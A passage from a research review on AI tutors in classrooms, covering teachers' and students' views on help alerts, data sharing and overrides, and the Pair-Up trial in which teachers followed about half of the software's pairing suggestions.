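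In one storyboard, students could ask for help through the software by raising a virtual hand that their classmates could not see. A German teacher with ten years' experience found this "kind of artificial", but Nagashima and colleagues note that North American teachers had responded well to the same idea. The difference could reflect school culture or just which teachers were in the two small samples.

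The teachers also wanted access to students' learning data and were generally reluctant to let students decide whether to share it. One assumed that low-performing students would opt out, leaving an overview of only the strong students. This would be a serious problem for flagging, because a detector cannot flag students whose data it does not receive.

### What an AI may infer, remember and pass on

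A tutor built on a language model can also learn about a student through conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, asked 15 US educators how much of this they would allow in career exploration, where an AI might talk to students about jobs, simulate those jobs and work out what interests each student. The participants included classroom teachers, school leaders, a counsellor and homeschooling parents. They described their current practice, watched a five-minute video of a possible system and then designed their own by arranging cards on a digital board. Twelve finished their boards.

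These educators chose different levels of automation for different parts of the system. Chen and colleagues separate five decisions in their designs: what information the AI uses to write a response, when it draws inferences from a student's activity, whether information carries over to a later session, who can see it, and what anyone does about it.

When a student clicks through a simulation of a nurse's day, the AI can record that the student finished it, but "interested in nursing" is an inference. An engineering teacher warned that students would click through an activity that felt like a standardised test and produce "junk data". An industrial technology teacher wanted a timeline of when the AI reached decisions about a student's interests. A homeschooling father wanted to check such conclusions with the student, who might prefer architecture to the science that the AI had inferred.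 In these designs, the AI could still draw inferences, provided that people could see and correct them.

The educators disagreed about memory, which four of the twelve boards addressed. A principal kept a feature that would remember students' interests and choices. A primary-school STEM teacher rejected it because of restrictions on collecting and sharing student data. The engineering teacher suggested letting students download a record and upload it at the next session, so that they could choose whether anything carried over, but admitted this might be a burden.

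They also set limits on who would receive the information. The homeschooling father would show administrators a summary of a whole class or population and reserve individual patterns for a counsellor with a formal role in helping that student. The industrial technology teacher wanted the AI to "send a ping to the teacher" when a student seemed to be getting off track. The teacher would then interpret the situation and decide whether to redirect the student or end the activity.

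The information educators wanted to see often depended on how they planned to use it. A science teacher with about 170 students wanted to review what students were asking the AI to find those who needed to talk in person. The engineering teacher wanted a list of common questions to build into a lesson. Flagging individual students would be enough for the science teacher but not for the engineering teacher, because a question that half the class is asking calls for a change to the lesson and doesn't mark any one student as an exception.

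One participant, a former teacher who now homeschools, wanted limits on adults as well. She thought parents and teachers should enter "as little as possible" about a student, so that their assumptions would not drive the suggestions. She also thought that letting an adult filter out careers because of a student's disability could be too limiting. Teachers usually ask for overrides to protect students from the software's mistakes, but a mistaken override can also narrow a student's options.

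### Criteria for a good tool

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a two-day meeting of 61 US mathematics educators, held in June 2025 to work out how they would judge AI tools. Small groups tried ChatGPT on a teaching task of their choice, such as writing a culturally responsive word problem for students from Mexico. The next day, participants wrote rubrics listing the qualities that mattered to them, with descriptions of good and poor performance.

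Demszky and colleagues analysed 211 criteria from 55 teachers and sorted them under 18 labels. Teachers most often mentioned trustworthiness and transparency (27 teachers), followed by accuracy and accessibility (26 each). Saving time and effort appeared in 20 teachers' rubrics, as did encouraging students to struggle productively with the mathematics. Teacher control, which includes approvals, editing and steering the tool, is one of seven labels that together account for only 60 of the 297 mentions.

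Control therefore seems less important to teachers here than in the pairing survey, but the task may explain this. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for a word problem reads the draft before any student does, so the teacher already has control and mainly needs help judging the draft. In their rubrics, teachers asked for sources, reasons and admissions of uncertainty. One teacher's ideal tool "openly says 'I don't know' somewhat frequently", which is close to what developers call deferral. Another teacher required "accurate math 100% of time". If that teacher held a tutor to the same standard, even rare mistakes would rule out letting it act alone.

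Only 3% of the criteria treated the AI as a coach that might question a teacher's plan or suggest a better one. The rest treated it as an assistant carrying out the teacher's goals. The researchers counted only explicit cases of coaching, so 3% is probably an underestimate. The teachers who wanted warnings about risky pairings were asking for a little coaching. They may find it easier to accept criticism of one pairing than of how they teach.

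### What the preferences depend on

In these studies, teachers' willingness to hand over a decision seems to depend on the kind of decision, its stakes and how easily someone can undo it. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different countries, software and questions.

Teachers most readily hand over work that depends on what the software can record, such as tracking errors across thirty screens. *An AI Wish List From Teachers* (Ullman, 2025) found that teachers most consistently wanted help with repetitive tasks that need neither human judgement nor relationship-building. Many classroom decisions combine such tasks with work that does need a teacher's judgement or relationships. Pairing students is one example, which helps explain why teachers in the survey wanted the software to search for candidates and the teacher to decide.

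When an AI tutor picks an unsuitable equation, the student loses a few minutes. The stakes are higher when it infers a thirteen-year-old's interests. The principal in Chen and colleagues' study explained that her students had to choose two high-school pathways by February of eighth grade, so a hasty inference at that point could influence which courses they take. Several of the educators wanted AI to help students discover more careers but worried that it would steer them towards particular ones too early.

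How easily a decision can be reversed may matter as much as the stakes. A teacher can replace a problem that is too hard, and the student will probably forget it. A teacher can also separate two students who should never have worked together, but can't take back what one of them said. Similarly, an administrator who has seen a student's profile can't be made to forget it. This would explain why the German teachers spoke of changing unsuitable tasks afterwards, while the teachers in the pairing survey hesitated to let pairings go ahead without their involvement.

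How often a decision comes up also limits whether teachers can keep it. Approving every next problem for thirty students would leave a teacher little time for anything else, but pairings come up much less often, so it is practical for a teacher to approve each one. A teacher might well prefer to approve everything if it took no time.

Workload seems to be why teachers want the software's help, but in the pairing survey the prospect of being busy did not overcome their hesitation about automatic pairing. A heavy workload may therefore make teachers want more help without much changing their view of who should decide.

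### Wanting relief, refusing automation

Teachers want software to lighten their load, but they also want to approve its suggestions when they have the least time to do so. Stuck students have to wait for that approval, and a hurried teacher may approve a pairing without looking at it. Baum and Laux do not count such a formality as oversight.

The refusal can still be reasonable. Suppose checking a proposed pair takes 15 seconds, and one proposal in 50 would put together two students who must not work together. A teacher who catches every such case spends 12.5 minutes checking for each bad pairing prevented. A teacher who expects a bad pairing to ruin the rest of the lesson would accept that. If only one proposal in 500 were bad, preventing each bad pairing would take 125 minutes, and the refusal would be harder to justify. Teachers who have only seen a storyboard can't know which error rate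 is closer to the truth, so it is sensible for them to start out cautious. Some might relax after a few months with an accurate system.

What teachers want to do with the time they save also matters. *Relief or Displacement?* (Dangol, Kotiyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that teachers who save time with generative AI report using it for individual feedback and for adapting lessons to different students. Teachers with that aim would gain little by handing over their conversations with students. Pairing students is a less clear case, because it takes time away from those conversations but also draws on what teachers learn from them.

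Teachers could avoid part of the dilemma by making some decisions before the lesson. The German teachers' wish to add information about past groups fits this approach, as does a district leader's request in Chen and colleagues' study that the AI draw on the district's materials first. A teacher could list the pairs that must never work together and let the software match everyone else automatically. The software would then use the teacher's knowledge even when the teacher was busy at another desk. However, such a list takes time to prepare, and it would miss recent changes, such as two friends falling out at lunch.

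Another compromise is to let a pairing go ahead unless the teacher objects within a set time. Many of the teachers would probably dislike this, given their hesitation about automatic pairing, but they might accept it for pairs the software rates as low-risk.

Teachers also don't want every decision that software could pass to them. In other design research, they were reluctant to settle disputes between students and software over mastery estimates. A system that sent teachers every disagreement would respect their authority but add to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

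### Stated preferences and behaviour in class

Before anyone spends money building the software, storyboards and surveys can show which arrangements teachers find acceptable in principle. But teachers are usually not busy when they answer questions about being busy, so their answers cannot establish whether they would still read the explanation for the tenth pairing of a noisy lesson, or how often their choices would differ from the software's.

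The stories shown to interviewees can influence their answers. In one of Nagashima and colleagues' storyboards for students, the AI forms the groups, and in the bad ending the teacher cannot change them when a student asks. The teachers saw nearly identical stories from their own point of view. Anyone who has just seen a teacher unable to change a decision is likely to ask for an override. The researchers chose extreme cases and paired each bad ending with a good one to make the responses fairer, but we learn less about the arrangements in between. The researchers also knew that most teachers in Germany had never used AI-based learning software in class, so many interviewees were probably imagining a tool they had not tried.

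Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty while developing their method. When they asked educators open questions about what they wanted from an AI, the educators could describe their students' needs but struggled to say what the AI should do or what they would want to control. Storyboards made the possibilities clearer, but many of the educators' ideas then stayed close to the storyboards. The researchers switched to the video and the editable cards, and recorded at which stage of the interview each idea first appeared. That record helps separate the concerns educators brought with them from their reactions to the material. Even so, one participant said she did not know enough about AI to see how it could help her.

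Study participants may also differ from teachers in general. Demszky and colleagues selected theirs from more than 300 applicants and deliberately included a range of attitudes, yet 74% rated themselves as not sceptical of AI. Eight of the 55 teachers had written their rubrics in groups, and the researchers counted each group's rubric once for every member, so some mentions are duplicates. The counts are a reasonable guide to what these teachers thought of after a day with ChatGPT, but a poor basis for estimating how many teachers nationally would insist on an override.

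Records of lessons can reveal habits that teachers may not mention in an interview. NC State (2026) describes a study of teachers who used AI tutors in middle-school mathematics. The researchers interviewed nine teachers about how they decided which students needed a visit, and also examined how teachers actually divided their time. According to AlphaGalileo's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, teachers often went back to students they had already helped. Few teachers count their visits, so a teacher could want to divide attention fairly and still miss the same students in every lesson.

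## Where do students disagree with teachers about flags and control?

A flag can reveal something a student would have preferred to keep from the teacher. Few studies have collected both teachers' and school students' views on the same designs. One exception is *Designing for Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019), which draws on interviews with 10 middle-school teachers and 14 students from two large US cities. All 24 had used adaptive learning software in class, and 21 had used an AI tutor.

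### Showing each side the other's reactions

The researchers used speed dating, as Nagashima and colleagues later did in Germany. In four half-hour sessions, two teachers and two students looked at 11 storyboards about common classroom problems and then drafted ideas of their own. The other 20 participants each had a session of about an hour. They read the storyboards in random order, gave their first reaction to each and rated it as positive, negative or neutral. In a step that Nagashima and colleagues didn't include, the interviewer then showed them notes on how earlier teachers and students had reacted, and asked about views that conflicted with their own. Anyone could stop to write a new storyboard, which the next participant would see.

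By the end there were 24 ideas. The method let teachers and students negotiate without meeting, which may have made it easier for a thirteen-year-old to object to something teachers liked. But it also meant that fewer people rated the later ideas, including the one students ended up liking best.

### Alerts about frustration and misbehaviour

Teachers gave their highest ratings to a system that would assess how well their own explanations had worked, because students often say they understand when they don't. They also liked a live ranking of students by need for help. Several wanted the ranking to reflect what kind of help each student needed and how much. One would start with students who could quickly get moving again, unless a child was about to become completely frustrated. Students generally liked the ranking too. One said that students sometimes can't ask for help because they don't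 know what they are struggling with.

Teachers and students disagreed about alerts for frustration, off-task behaviour and gaming the system. Teachers expected these alerts to help them decide whom to visit and whether to offer comfort or praise. Students were happy for the teacher to learn that they needed help, but one called alerts about emotions "really creepy", and another described alerts about misbehaviour as "basically the AI ratting out the child".

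Students responded by writing new storyboards. In the one they rated highest, the tutor asks the student's permission, case by case, before showing the teacher certain kinds of information. Teachers generally agreed that the tutor should ask before reporting emotions. If the student refused, the tutor could privately suggest ways to deal with frustration. One student also wanted to choose how the teacher responded, because sometimes it was enough for the teacher to know how the student felt.

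This agreement covered emotions. It would be harder to extend to gaming the system, because a student clicking through the hints has an obvious reason to refuse permission.

### The stuck student who declines help

In another of the students' favourite ideas, the tutor would respond to wheel-spinning by first suggesting that the stuck student ask the teacher or a classmate for help. It would alert the teacher only if the student ignored the suggestion and was still stuck a few minutes later. Some teachers wanted the alert immediately. One objected that students shouldn't have the option to keep working alone, "because honestly it hasn't been working".

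Some teachers and students proposed a compromise where the system immediately notifies the teacher that it suggested asking for help and that the student did something else. The student no longer controls when the teacher finds out, but the teacher knows the student chose to keep trying and can decide to wait. If the teacher walks straight over anyway, the student's choice has no effect.

Both groups liked the invisible hand raise. One student avoided asking questions in class because of a reputation as "the smart one". Students also liked a system that would track the teacher's movements and point out students the teacher had not visited recently. Most teachers liked this too, but a few felt judged, and one complained that it was "just too much in my business now". Their objection is similar to the students' objection to misbehaviour alerts.

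### Contested estimates and hidden data

Earlier field research had suggested that teachers might want the final word when a student disputes the tutor's estimate of the student's mastery. Students liked this idea because they felt their teacher knew them better than the software. Teachers rated it among the worst of the 24 ideas. They thought it a poor use of their time, and one said, "I would just trust the tutor on this one". Another worried that, if students saw the AI as a kind of teacher, it would set one teacher against another. Some suggested that the system give the student a short quiz on the disputed skill instead.

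A quiz would settle most of these disputes with better evidence than a teacher's impression, and it takes no teacher time. It would work less well for a student who knows the material but does badly on quizzes, who might still need a teacher to overrule the software.

The other unexpected result is that students gave a low ranking, third from the bottom, to one student's proposal to let students hide all their live data from the teacher. Teachers liked it least of all the ideas. Students wanted to be able to hide some things, such as inferred emotions, but one said there shouldn't be a "blanket option" when the AI detects that someone is really struggling.

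Students also disliked a teacher's proposal that the system tell them whenever it had alerted the teacher. One said this would make them "really anxious", and that students shouldn't know about the alert if the system wasn't going to ask their permission.

### Trust and control in German schools

Nagashima and colleagues compared their students and teachers more systematically. They sorted the interviews into 438 narrow themes and looked for a teacher theme on the same topic as each student theme, whether or not the two agreed, which produced 55 pairs. They discarded student themes without a match, so a concern that only students raised could not show up as a disagreement.

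Students said they trusted their teachers more than an AI because teachers knew them as people, but many teachers expected the opposite. One teacher thought students would suspect a teacher of forming groups just to separate troublemakers, and would more readily accept the same groups from a computer. Nagashima and colleagues warn that teachers who expect students to trust an AI more may offer less help than their students would like.

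Students and teachers also disagreed about data. Students were willing to share their learning data with their own teacher, but not with classmates or parents, and wanted to know what the system shared and with whom. The teachers did not want students to make those decisions. One asked how far teaching and learning is "a democratic process". Another thought that students who didn't know about the alerts might work under less pressure, but only until they noticed that the teacher kept turning up after mistakes.

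Students may want to know the rules in advance but not want a message every time the system applies them. That would reconcile the German students' wish for openness with the American students' dislike of being told about alerts.

Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2026), in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, look more closely at what students want to control. They also interviewed 16 German secondary students. The students' ages, school years and number of coded remarks match those in the paired comparison, so these are almost certainly the same interviews and don't independently support its findings.

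The students' wish for control varied with the decision. It was strongest for data: one student said of it, "[The data] is what I am", and another expected to feel more anxious about seeing the teacher the next day. It was weakest for the choice of tasks, where many students preferred to leave the decision to the teacher or the AI. A twelve-year-old expected many classmates to pick easy tasks to get more free time. Opinions on help were mixed, since some students liked having a tutor that could notice every problem and others thought only a person could tell whether they had understood. In group work, they were happy for AI to organise things but doubted that it understood friendships. (Students who used pairing software in real lessons also wanted a say in their partners.)

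Students and teachers mostly agree about tasks. The teachers wanted to be able to override the AI's choices, and the students thought teachers should have the final say. But whether a student trusts this arrangement depends on the teacher. One sixteen-year-old avoided communicating with a current teacher they disliked, and would probably be unhappy with a system that automatically called that teacher over.

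### How far learners should override the system

University instructors seem more willing to let learners overrule the software. In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Wu, Tang and Ericson (2025) asked 15 undergraduates and 10 programming instructors who should decide what help a student receives. They then asked 172 students in an introductory course the same question.

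| Who decides | Students interviewed | Instructors interviewed | Students surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 3 | – | 23% |
| The student, with suggestions from the system | 8 | 3 | 53% |
| The system, unless the student overrides it | 2 | 6 | 20% |
| The system alone | 1 | – | 4% |

The survey figures cover the type of help, such as a hint or a worked example. Answers about the amount of help were similar. The interview counts omit one student and one instructor whom the paper does not place in any of the four rows.

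Nine of the ten instructors therefore accepted that learners could go against the system. They disagreed with most students about who should decide by default, mainly because they feared that too many choices would overwhelm beginners. Three instructors doubted that the system's picture of a student would be accurate, and concluded that the learner should always have the final say. But the same number feared that learners would abuse the help, for example by getting full solutions to their homework.

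These results apply to flags only indirectly because they concern undergraduates rejecting hints, which changes what appears on the screen. When a thirteen-year-old rejects a flag, it also changes what the teacher knows.

### Should a student be able to refuse a flag?

The best evidence on how students feel about flags comes from a study of adults. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of a learning system. In one video the system displayed a hint, and in another it announced that a teacher would soon come to help. Students rated their anxiety at 2.22 out of 5 for the hint and 3.84 for the teacher, though they thought the two were about equally likely to improve their grades. When the videos mentioned that a camera was tracking gaze or facial expressions, anxiety about the hint rose to 3.93. The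 camera videos always came last, which may have increased the difference.

In their comments, students objected to losing control over when they got help and to classmates seeing the teacher come over. One wrote that "the computer calling over a teacher for me is not okay". Nagashima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between students and teachers in their study to adolescents' limited ability to judge their own learning, but that can't be the whole explanation if adults also object to flags.

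Han and colleagues recommend that the system first tell the student privately that they may be struggling and offer a tip, and only then ask whether they want the teacher's help. This is useful because many flags are wrong and the student often knows why. For example, a student flagged as idle can reply that they are working on paper. One autistic participant expected their facial expressions to trigger unnecessary attention. If they could decline help, the teacher would at least not be sent over each time.

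Flags rely on what students ask an AI, but Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* that students may ask fewer questions if instructors can read the chats. Their dashboard hides the chats by default and shows instructors a summary of each session and possible risks, such as asking for direct answers. It still lists students by name and doesn't let them opt out. Some teachers share the worry about surveillance. One teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

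The main argument against letting students refuse help is that those who need it most may be the most likely to refuse it. The German teacher who expected low performers to withhold their data made this point, and so did the American teacher who wanted to hear about wheel-spinning immediately.

In the earlier example of a class with three stuck students, the detector at its middle setting flags 2.4 of the three on average, along with 2.7 of the other 27. Suppose it asks each flagged student for permission before alerting the teacher, and that 90% of the students who are fine refuse, as do 40% of those who are stuck. Nobody has measured these rates in a classroom. The teacher would then hear about 1.4 stuck students and 0.3 others on average. The share of alerts that are correct would rise from 47% to about 84%, but the teacher would learn of fewer than half of the stuck students.

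Supporters of refusal can reply that it need not be final. Under the students' proposal for wheel-spinning, refusing only delays the alert, so a student who refuses appears on the teacher's list only if they are still stuck a few minutes later. This keeps much of the benefit of asking, though some students will spend a few more minutes on fruitless practice. For performance data, this seems better than a permanent right to refuse, which most of the American students didn't want.

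Emotions are different, because inferring them is more intrusive and both groups in the American study favoured asking the student before telling the teacher. But if the system asks only when it detects frustration and then reports that the student declined, the teacher can guess that the student was frustrated. To prevent this, a refusal would have to look the same to the teacher as no detection at all.

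Refusal may also make the software less accurate for some groups. In 2019, researchers emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students to ask whether they would share data for learning analytics. Women were more likely to respond than men, and Black students were less likely to respond. A model trained on the students who agree could therefore work less well for the rest, and in an opinion piece for Inside Higher Ed, the researchers warn that rushing to offer opt-outs may hurt students. Florian Schaub, a co-author of the research, told the University of Michigan School of Information that this was no reason to deny students a choice, but that developers would need to adjust their models carefully. A school could also ask for permission to flag students separately from permission to train the detector on their data, so that a student who declines flags could still contribute data.

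Constant requests would burden students, and four of the 15 undergraduates Wu and colleagues interviewed did not want to make a decision every time they needed help. A class could instead agree on standing rules, such as immediate alerts for wheel-spinning and no alerts about emotions without permission. Students may later change their minds. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) reports that attitudes to sharing learning data depended on the context and shifted after group discussion. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that teachers guide such discussions, start with one feature of the system and return to the subject during the school year.

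## What happened when teachers could override suggestions in real lessons?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and several partner universities also studied the pairing of students in real mathematics lessons, whereas storyboards and surveys record reactions to imagined ones. They first had a hidden person play the part of the software, and later built a tool that made suggestions by itself. In both trials, students worked alone with an AI tutor, and some temporarily switched to working with a classmate who could help them.

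### A person behind the scenes

*Designing Hybrid Human-AI Orchestration Tools for Individual and Collaborative Activities* (Echeverria, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared three policies for pairing students, in a trial with 118 students and three teachers from a US middle school. Depending on the policy, the students, the teacher or the AI system identified who needed help and who could give it. A person behind the scenes carried out the pairings under every policy, and also chose the pairs when the AI was supposed to be in control. The trial was a technology probe, which puts a rough version of a tool into its real setting to learn what people need from it.

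Echeverria and colleagues also held workshops and interviews with students and teachers. They concluded that students, teachers and the AI should share control in a way that suits the class, the teacher and what the students already know, and they didn't recommend any one of the three policies. For instance, students in a strong class could probably find a helper themselves, but in a weak class few students can help, so somebody has to know who they are.

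The probe is better evidence about sharing control than about how well real software would pair students. A person chose the pairs under the "AI" policy and could use common sense that an algorithm lacks, so students and teachers may have got better pairs than software would have given them.

Before building their pairing tool, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SimPairing*, simulated several rules on records of past lessons to see whether a simple rule could find enough partners. On average, a rule based on which students were wheel-spinning at that moment could pair most struggling students, even with some pairs ruled out. This makes it more practical for a teacher to list students who must not work together. But pairs were harder to find when a rule required a bigger gap in knowledge between partners, and a rule that worked in one class could run short of partners in another.

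### How Pair-Up suggests a pair

The resulting tool, Pair-Up, connects two AI tutors. Lynnette teaches equation solving to students working alone, with hints and feedback on each step. APTA is for pairs. One student, the Solver, works on an equation without direct help from the software. The other, the Tutor, marks each step as right or wrong and gives advice by chat, while the software coaches the Tutor in the mathematics and in how to help. Partners often sit apart, and each sees only the other's alias.

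Yang, Lu and colleagues, in *Technology Ecosystem for Orchestrating Dynamic Transitions*, describe how a teacher forms a pair:

1. The teacher sees a card for each student. An icon shows whether the student is idle, misusing the software, making many errors, making many attempts or doing well, and a bar shows how many problems the student has solved. The teacher can sort the cards by any of these.
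2. If the teacher turns on suggestions, Pair-Up highlights possible Solvers and Tutors. It uses whichever rule the teacher has chosen: random pairing, or the knowledge rule, which looks for Solvers among students making slow progress.
3. The teacher selects a Solver. Under the knowledge rule, Pair-Up then suggests three Tutors who are ahead on the skills that the Solver is struggling with.
4. The teacher selects one of the three, or anyone else, and compares the two students' skills side by side.
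5. The teacher picks an assignment of three equations and starts the collaboration. It ends when the pair finishes or when the teacher separates them.

Overriding a suggestion takes no extra work, since the teacher just selects a different card. Pair-Up requires the teacher to approve pairings, but this delays students very little because they can keep solving equations with Lynnette while they wait.

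### Twenty-two lessons

Yang and colleagues tried Pair-Up with five teachers and 199 students at a suburban public school near Pittsburgh. Each of the 11 classes used it for two lessons of 33 to 37 minutes, and the first lesson began with a seven-minute video. Students spent about 40 minutes working alone and 12 minutes in pairs. The teachers started 210 collaborations, ranging from 6 to 37 per class.

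| Teacher | When they paired students | What they said about choosing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At different times | Looked at skill bars first, then at the suggestions; sometimes overrode them as an experiment |
| 2 | All at once | Thought some of the suggestions were good |
| 3 (special education) | All at once | Liked the suggestions, but considered changing one pair |
| 4 | At different times | Preferred to choose pairs himself because he knew the students |
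| 5 | At different times | Often paired friends |

The special-education teacher paired everyone at once so she could give instructions once and make the change easier for her students. She used a desktop computer and found the class harder to manage than usual. Teacher 4 carried a tablet and found the lesson easier. He could pair two students in moments while walking around, when he might normally have spent five minutes helping one of them. He thought sitting at a desk would have taken him away from the class.

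Teachers ended 22% of the collaborations themselves, and the rest stopped when the students finished their equations. Teacher 1 separated students once they had begun to master the skill, while teacher 5 listened for conversations that had turned into chit-chat. The cards could help teachers decide when students had begun to master the skill, but not when their conversation had drifted off topic.

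### How often teachers followed the suggestions

Teachers followed Pair-Up's suggestions in 48% of their pairings, ranging from 23% for one teacher to 86% for another. The paper also gives an average of 6.4 followed suggestions per session, which over 22 sessions would come to 141 of the 210 collaborations, or 67%. That average may leave out some sessions, but the figures are too inconsistent to support an estimate more precise than "about half".

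For the other half, the published figure combines pairings in which the teacher rejected a suggestion, ignored it or never turned suggestions on, so not all of them were overrides. Suppose a teacher forms 12 pairs. Six match the suggestions, two replace a suggestion the teacher has read, and the teacher forms the other four with suggestions turned off. This teacher follows the software in 50% of pairings but overrides only two of the eight suggestions they see, or 25%.

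A match doesn't prove that the software influenced the teacher either. The teachers generally wanted to pair students who were doing well with students who were struggling, which is also the aim of the knowledge rule. In a class of 19, a teacher who picked a Solver's partner at random would match one of the three suggested Tutors 17% of the time. If all three were among the six strongest students, a teacher who ignored the suggestions and picked one of those six at random would match half the time. Three of the five teachers said they found the suggestions helpful, so some of the matches probably weren't coincidental.

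Of the suggestions teachers followed, 82% came from the knowledge rule and 18% from random pairing. Teachers chose which rule to use, so these figures may mostly reflect which rule they turned on more often. They don't give the share of each rule's suggestions that teachers accepted.

### Tom and Roy

The clearest example of a teacher having information that the software lacked involves two students whom the researchers call Tom and Roy. Pair-Up had data on their work with equations but not on their relationship. The special-education teacher said theirs was the only pair she was considering changing, because of their past interactions: "They don't get along."

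The paper doesn't report whether the teacher changed the pair, or which student was to help the other, so the details of the following version are invented. Roy is making slow progress on dividing both sides of an equation, and Pair-Up highlights him as a possible Solver. The teacher selects his card, and the tool suggests three Tutors. Tom has the highest skill bars, but as Tutor he would be marking Roy's steps as wrong, and the teacher expects them to quarrel. She selects Ana instead, checks that Ana has mastered division, and starts the collaboration. Ana is slightly less expert than Tom, but Roy is more likely to listen to her.

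The researchers may have counted this as a followed suggestion, because Ana was also one of the three. A short list lets a teacher avoid a bad pair while still using the software's information about skills, but the override rate then leaves out some of the teacher's most useful judgements.

This teacher had only seven students, so three suggestions would have covered half of Roy's classmates. She also paired everyone at once, so separating Tom and Roy could have forced her to break up another pair. Changing one pair is easier in a larger class where most students work alone.

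Teachers also overrode suggestions for reasons that had little to do with correcting a mistake. Teacher 1 sometimes changed a pair "just to see how certain students would work together". Teacher 5 paired friends because they would be more direct with each other, and he had only two lessons to get students talking. He said he might mix them up over a whole school year. The knowledge rule is designed to close gaps in skill, so a teacher with a different aim will override it even when it works as intended.

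### The students nobody paired

Twenty students never worked with a partner. When working alone, they made an error or asked for a hint on their first attempt at 23% of steps, compared with 15% for everyone else. They also took longer per step, 34 seconds compared with 23. By these measures, the teachers left out some of the students who most needed help.

They may have had good reasons. Teacher 2 had students who worked badly with others and wanted to be alone, and teacher 4 preferred to help students himself before pairing them. Yang and colleagues think teachers may also have overlooked some students. But teachers chose who collaborated rather than assigning students at random, so the other students may have made fewer errors partly because a classmate had helped them. The evidence for the difference in speed is also weak. The reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test,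 and a two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The follow rate counts only the pairs that teachers formed, so it excludes these twenty students. If Pair-Up highlighted one of them as a possible Solver for both lessons and the teacher did nothing, the follow rate would stay the same. When a teacher must approve each suggestion, doing nothing is the easiest way to reject one, and it is hard to distinguish from not noticing the suggestion.

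The records also only weakly support the teachers' account of how they chose roles. Students who served only as Tutors made somewhat fewer errors than those who served only as Solvers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sixty-four students took both roles at different times.

Even well-chosen pairs didn't always have useful conversations. The researchers found that only 13% of what students wrote to each other involved reasoning or explanation. Another 44% moved the work along without much explanation, for example by giving the answer, and 43% had little to do with mathematics. One Tutor relayed the software's hint by typing out the next line of an equation for the Solver to enter, and added, "thats what i was told to tell you".

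Nobody can tell from this trial whether the teachers' own pairs learned more than the suggested ones would have. The researchers were testing whether the arrangement was workable, so they had no comparison group and did not measure learning gains. A fair test would randomly choose between the teacher's pair and the software's each time a teacher wanted to override a suggestion. Teachers would have good reason to refuse this for pairs like Tom and Roy, but might accept it when they had only a mild preference.

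### The control students wanted

Pair-Up did not let students choose their partners. Of the 171 who answered a survey afterwards, 59% wished they could have chosen, 33% answered "maybe" and 8% said no. When asked what they wanted to know in advance, 37% wanted to know both when they would switch and who their partner would be, 27% only who, and 22% only when, while 14% were happy to know neither. One student found the switch "a little annoying at times" because it came in the middle of a question.

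Three of the five teachers preferred students not to know who their partners were. The teachers' reasons included fewer social problems, less off-topic chat and less shouting across the room. In the special-education class, anonymity might also prevent students from teasing a classmate for being the "Tutor". But students could and did give their names in the chat. Attempts to find out or confirm who the partner was were the most common kind of message with little mathematical content, so anonymity used up part of the pairs' short time together.

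Teacher 1 would have let students influence when they collaborated, but not fully control it, because some "will just mess around". However, students know useful things, such as whom they argued with that morning. Yang and colleagues suggest letting students list preferred and blocked partners, or propose several partners, one of whom the teacher would pick. The teacher would still make the final decision in both cases. A blocked list might have kept Tom and Roy apart without the teacher having to notice the problem during the lesson, but it could also leave an unpopular student with nobody to work with. The researchers see a similar danger in teachers' choices, since students with a reputation for working badly with others may get fewer chances to collaborate.

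Two of the teachers asked for a version that would form the pairs automatically and leave the teacher only to review and confirm them. This is closer to automatic pairing than Yang and colleagues might have expected from their survey, though teachers would still have made the final decision.

All five teachers said they would probably use technology like this in their regular lessons. But they were volunteers who had used it for two lessons per class, and teacher 4 had picked a class he considered more advanced because he thought less experienced students would struggle with two tutoring systems. Pairing suggestions may also be unusually easy to override, because teachers know their students and can see how they get on, whereas judging whether a hint suits a student means reading that student's work. Both AI tutors in this trial also worked with equations that software can mark step by step.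 Skill bars based on a language model's grading of free text would be less reliable for comparing two students.

### Newer classroom records

Pair-Up's 48% still seems to be the closest thing to a published override rate for decisions made during lessons. Newer studies have larger logs, but they record other behaviour. Jin and colleagues analysed 15 classes in which teachers frequently used a dashboard button to mark a student as helped. The button clicks show which students teachers visited, but not why they passed over the others.

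*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes a 2025 pilot with 21 teachers in Washington state. Researchers counted assignments, submissions and resubmissions, and recorded whether teachers returned feedback through the platform. These measures do not show how often teachers disagreed with the AI's grades. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) report that AI-generated information about students' growth led teachers to adjust their teaching in real time. They describe this information as strengthening teachers' judgement without replacing it, but that description does not show how often the two conflicted.

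*LearnLens* (2025) provides some evidence about which suggestions teachers are likely to reject. Teachers in the study trusted an AI's summaries of what students had written and the gaps it found in their answers, but were sceptical when it recommended changes to lesson plans, which call for broader knowledge of teaching. Teacher 1's habit of checking the skill bars before the suggested pairs fits this pattern, since the bars report students' work and the pairs are recommendations. But the LearnLens teachers were reviewing a dashboard with researchers, so they had more time to think than a teacher has in class.

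Like Pair-Up's teachers, the 117 teachers in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) differed markedly, in this case in how they edited AI-written feedback. An average override rate would therefore poorly predict what any one teacher will do. A school would learn more from a log of each suggestion displayed, whether the teacher opened it and what the teacher did next. Teachers could also tap a reason, such as "already helped" or "don't get along", although many would probably skip this in a 35-minute lesson.

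## Does flagging change whom teachers help, and do students learn more?

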